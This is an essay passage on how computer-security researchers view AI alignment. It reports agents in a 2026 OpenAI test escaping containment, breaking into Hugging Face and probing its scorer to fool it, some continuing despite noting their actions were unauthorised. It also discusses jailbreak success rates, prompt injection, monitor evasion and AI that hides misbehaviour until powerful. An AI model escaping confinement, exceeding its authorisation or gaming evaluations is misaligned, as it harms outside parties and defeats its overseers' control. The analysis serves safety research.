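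He is also fairly hopeful. In a 2025 passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Schneier wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", because a model has no way to mark which parts of its input carry authority. A year later, he and Raghavan wrote that models had become much better at resisting it, and predicted that genie behaviour would improve too. Both statements can be true, since a model can resist most attacks without resisting all of them. By Pope's 99% argument, a falling failure rate helps more with genie behaviour than with prompt injection, because genie behaviour involves no outside attacker, although the agent itself may be looking for a shortcut.

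### The Hugging Face incident

Schneier and Raghavan's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally prevent hacking and kept the models in an environment without direct internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Schneier and Raghavan compare the AI to a genie that took its goal of a high score literally. Nobody told it to attack anyone, and they write that OpenAI, Hugging Face and the AI were "ostensibly on the same side".

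That description is odd when applied to Hugging Face, which had to defend itself as it would against any intruder. Even when the user sees no attacker, genie behaviour may look like an attack to everyone else.

Renato Marinho, chief research officer at the security firm Morphus Labs, responded to the general alarm a few days before their essay came out. In the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the “Autonomous Attacker” Is Your Own AI Model*, he pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately switched the safeguards off, so the test measured the most the models could do, not how a product with safeguards would behave. He agreed that there was no external adversary, but he treated the escape as a classic containment failure and advised companies to isolate such tests much more strictly. He also suggested reading OpenAI's account sceptically, because announcing that a model is dangerously powerful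 is good marketing.

Marinho is right that the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this. But the missing filters explain only why the models would hack the targets they had been given, not why they went after a company outside the test.

Investigators corrected some of the story in August. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that related behaviour had appeared during training, and that some agents noted that their actions were arguably unauthorised but carried on.

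These findings count against part of Schneier's account. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) had written in July that the model stole a solution because it "didn't understand the difference" between stealing one and doing the work. A clearer request may help if an agent misunderstands, but if it recognises a limit and ignores it, developers need to change what it pursues or confine it better. The golem seems a better comparison here than the literal-minded Dionysus, though an agent's written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to what it understands.

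The incident is also a warning about the Genie coefficient, since OpenAI's test already had several of the features that Schneier and Raghavan recommend, including a walled-off system and tasks that may have been impossible. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22%. Impossible tasks seem to bring out genie behaviour, but anyone who sets them needs a test system that the agents can't escape.

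Schneier concluded that every attempt at control is futile, including kill switches and a pause in AI research. He argues that most such measures apply in only one country, and that most don't affect models people run on their own machines. He would rather give defenders the best AI available. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model because the leading American ones blocked its requests.

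This is his clearest disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI everywhere. He accepts that any regulation would have to be global, but rejects regulation because global agreement "feels like an impossible prospect". Their disagreement is therefore at least partly about politics, and someone who thought a treaty was achievable could accept much of what Schneier says about genies and still want a halt.

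Schneier also thinks companies should be held responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the internet. One reader replied that prosecutors could prove Morris's intent, whereas OpenAI seemed merely reckless. By September, Schneier sounded less fatalistic about control in general. He and Raghavan wrote that laws, unions and courts had eventually shaped earlier technologies once sold as inevitable, though usually only after much preventable damage.

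## What other security researchers accept and reject

Security researchers who have written about alignment mostly agree with Yudkowsky that safety is hard to add afterwards and that passing ordinary tests proves little. They disagree much more about where the defences should go and how much to worry before anything has failed.

### Designing safety in

*Security Mindset* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if nobody designed a system to resist a certain failure, it will have that failure. The post is by elspood, a practitioner who had been attacking and defending computer systems for a living since 2000. To make developers think ahead, elspood asked them to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as someone ordering 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, or trying to pay −$100 and getting a refund.

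This claim is too strong when applied to AI. Developers train models instead of specifying them line by line, and models have learned many good behaviours that nobody designed, such as interpreting loosely worded requests. But elspood allows that a project might get lucky, and it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that safety may arise without being designed but nobody should count on it.

Another of elspood's lessons comes from a client who failed the same security test every year. The flaw, cross-site scripting, lets an attacker plant code in a web page so that other visitors' browsers run it. Each year the client wrote a more complicated filter to block the last attack, and elspood got past it with a new one. The real fix was to encode whatever users typed so that browsers would treat it as text. Like Coral's hashed passwords, this frees the designer from having to guess what an attacker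 will try. elspood still recommends listing known attacks, because it took the industry many bad fixes to understand the good one.

elspood spent years looking for fixes that make a whole class of mistakes impossible, and found ones that scale for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. Often they worked by taking a dangerous function away from developers, which elspood doubts most AI researchers would accept.

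elspood also wrote in the post that real assurance requires formal proofs and that these are "provably impossible", but gave up most of this in the comments. A reader pointed out that the mathematics rules out only a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. A checker can still approve the programs it can prove safe and send the rest back for rewriting. elspood agreed that software could have proofs of many or even all of the security properties people want. elspood also wrote that alignment differs from software security in many ways, and could imagine people solving alignment first.

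Twenty years of this work is good evidence that complicated systems are hard to secure, but much weaker evidence for the post's conclusion that people should expect an extremely powerful unaligned AI to cause total annihilation by default. elspood says the chain of events leading to annihilation is a matter of intuition.

### Nine thousand papers

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has spent much of his career breaking other people's defences for machine-learning systems. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he described this experience as a warning about where their field might be in ten years. The talk dates from about 2024, since he counts four years of results after a 2020 paper.

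His subject was adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. In one case, a classifier labels a picture of a tabby cat correctly with 88% confidence. After changes that a person can hardly see, it labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

Training uses an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters little by little and reduce its errors. An attacker uses the same algorithm to adjust the pixels instead, so that the error grows. Anyone who can train a model can therefore attack it, and Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence worked. Ordinary software has no equivalent method, so people have to look for its bugs one by one.

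Researchers had still made very little progress after ten years and more than 9,000 papers. Carlini showed a defence published that year at a top security conference, whose classifier got 92% of normal images right. When he ran the attack from the defence's own paper, accuracy rose to about 100%. An attack that improves the model is presumably pushing in the wrong direction, so he changed one character of the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences were much better than this one, but their progress had also levelled off. He conceded that researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem by letting the attacker see the whole model and change any pixel.

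Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time. An image classifier has an exact goal, which is to keep giving the original label when the image is altered. Nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and an automatic search would also need a measure of whether it was getting closer. Text makes the search harder still, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, asked whether text might be easier to defend, because it has far fewer possible inputs. Carlini thought it might, but he didn't think anyone knew how to check whether a language model's defence worked.

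He advised avoiding any problem that includes adversarial examples, because otherwise "you're going to lose." He said there were many ways to do this but didn't list them. One might be to build an agent that never reads text from strangers, so its developers don't have to make it resist every possible text.

### What a failed attack proves

Carlini also argued that people who worry about accidents should care about attackers. If someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by accident, because the attacker would have found any failure that could happen by chance. On this view, adversarial testing estimates the worst case even if nobody ever attacks the model.

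This works for a perfect attacker, who would find a bad input if there were one. Real testers can miss it. In Carlini's own demonstration, the defence's designers attacked it, failed to break it, and were one character away from finding that it could be broken. If Yudkowsky is right about optimization pressure, chance is also too weak a comparison, because an agent pursuing a goal may search better than the people who tested it.

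FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 shows how much the tester matters. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards, could make four leading models help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

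| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 that experts guided | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Judging by random search, about 2% of such jailbreaks work on Gemini, but 46% of the experts' jailbreaks worked. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and didn't find new kinds.

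Two models withstood the attacks, which is real progress since Carlini's talk, when he could say that all the popular jailbreaks worked. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which can be more powerful, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result is "not a certificate of safety." Even for fixed attacks, if the 1,000 tested were a fair sample, finding none that worked is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million variants, and 0.3% of 100 million would be 300,000 working jailbreaks. Coral made the same point with her example of a kilobyte of input.

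### Layers and alarms

Yudkowsky wants one main defence that should hold by itself. Boaz Barak, a Harvard cryptographer who used to work at Microsoft Research, doesn't expect to find one. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he writes that no "magic insight" will solve AI safety, and that computer security is the same. He wants defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, because any one may fail.

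Much of this is dull work that developers have to do in advance. Discovering a software flaw helps much less, for instance, if the maker has no way to send signed updates to its customers. Good practice also spreads slowly. Cryptographers knew by 1996 that the hash function MD5 had weaknesses, and practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Barak also considers detection more important than prevention. His colleague Butler Lampson used to say that burglars leave your house alone because you have an alarm, not because you have a lock. An attacker has to get past a model's refusals only once but has to avoid detection on every query. If a monitor had just a 5% chance of detecting each dangerous query, independently of the others, someone who needed 100 answers would have about a 0.6% chance of getting them all undetected.

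The risks may not be independent, though, just as they weren't for Amber's seven hidden keys. A trick that hides one query from the monitor may hide all 100. An alarm is also useless unless somebody can respond in time, and nobody is monitoring a model that a criminal runs on his own computer.

In practice, Barak and Yudkowsky both want layers of defence with a strong one at the centre. Barak wants AI systems to follow their specifications as reliably as the task demands, however high that standard is, and admits that nobody knows how to achieve this. They differ more over what happens if every layer fails. Barak thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, so he can accept layers that sometimes fail. Yudkowsky doubts that people could secure anything against an unaligned superintelligence.

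### Defences outside the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the protection outside the AI. Narayanan is known in security for identifying people in supposedly anonymous data. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether a request is dangerous usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as thousands of honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. Developers could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve the scanners that check incoming mail.

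The leaderboard measures whether models refuse recognisably harmful requests. That doesn't refute this, because a phisher can get help from a model without a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objected to blanket statements and said that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it. Because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

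In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against supplying the missing facts by telling the model more about its user. They say this would violate least privilege, the security principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, and would give attackers a new way to steal personal data. They extend their argument to misalignment, where they again want the main defences downstream, in better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, but they add that they are "not against model alignment."

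The extension is only partly convincing. Their 2024 essay was mainly about misuse, and in it they said the argument applied less strongly to problems such as reward hacking. An agent that floods a ticket queue to please its user has the relevant facts, and so, it seems, did some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The practical advice is more convincing, because a well-defended website is harder for both criminals and misaligned agents to break into.

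Narayanan and Kapoor took the case further in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), using the history of the internet. Worms spread through networks and caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies defended against them by improving their browsers and operating systems, testing and patching their software better, and paying outsiders to report flaws, not by restricting access to computers. Tools that find vulnerabilities on a scale no person can match have been free for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these tools have helped defenders more than attackers. They admit that the change was painful, that 15-year-olds took down leading websites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

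### Show a working attack

Hackers use the rude slogan "POC || GTFO" to demand that anyone reporting a vulnerability produce a proof of concept (a working demonstration) or go away. The pseudonymous writer lc (2023) recommended this custom to alignment researchers in the post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. "Wordcelism" is slang for relying too much on clever words.

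The custom would filter out a lot of speculation. The claim that AIXI would seize its reward channel rests only on an argument, whereas by 2026 there were dozens of demonstrations of reward hacking. Nobody has demonstrated an AI taking over, so a strict follower of the slogan would still give no credit to warnings of a takeover.

But a missing demonstration doesn't show that a system is safe. Felten would have wanted companies to stop using donotreply.com before anyone proved that the mail could leak, and nobody can demonstrate a flaw in a system that doesn't exist yet. The slogan puts the burden of proof on the critic, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the builder should have a positive argument for safety that makes few assumptions, each close to certain. Software companies can often wait for a demonstration because they can issue a patch afterward.

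### Losses a company can survive

Many companies do well with imperfect security. elspood mentions the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. A critic of Yudkowsky's dialogues brought up PayPal, which started with no idea that it would have to fight fraud, and succeeded largely because it became good at it.

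Companies can also ignore better designs for years. In 2017, daozaich, a commenter on MIRI's first dialogue who claimed to have worked as a security consultant and researcher, described the security mindset as focusing on failure modes and tradeoffs. daozaich called the usual way of logging in to websites horrible, even when the site stores only hashes, because the user sends the password itself. A fake site or malicious code on the real one can collect it. Cryptographers already knew how to let a browser prove that the user has the password without sending it, but daozaich complained that no one used a proper solution. Passkeys, which also let users log in without sending a secret, have since become common.

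Yudkowsky accepts part of the PayPal objection. In his sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral says that if software destroys nothing important when it fails, it is probably better to fix bugs as they show up. Amber has invested in a company that wants to build drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Coral asks whether the company could repay everyone if it lost a whole day's goods and cash, and whether daily checks against paper receipts would reveal a problem in time. Amber says no to both. PayPal, by contrast, lost money to fraud, which a company can repay, and it stayed in business long enough to learn.

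elspood thinks the first real example of certain AI failures has a high chance of killing everyone, in which case nobody could learn from it. Barak is more hopeful, but he doubts that AI can become safe the way aviation did. Only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but the industry took 50 years to cut its death rate roughly a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long.

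Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody will trust an AI with important decisions until it has done well at smaller ones. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This is plausible for a system that misbehaves openly, but one that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass the early trials. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can learn to detect it. Learning from failures as PayPal did would work for AI only if small failures came before big ones and resembled them enough for people to recognise the warning.
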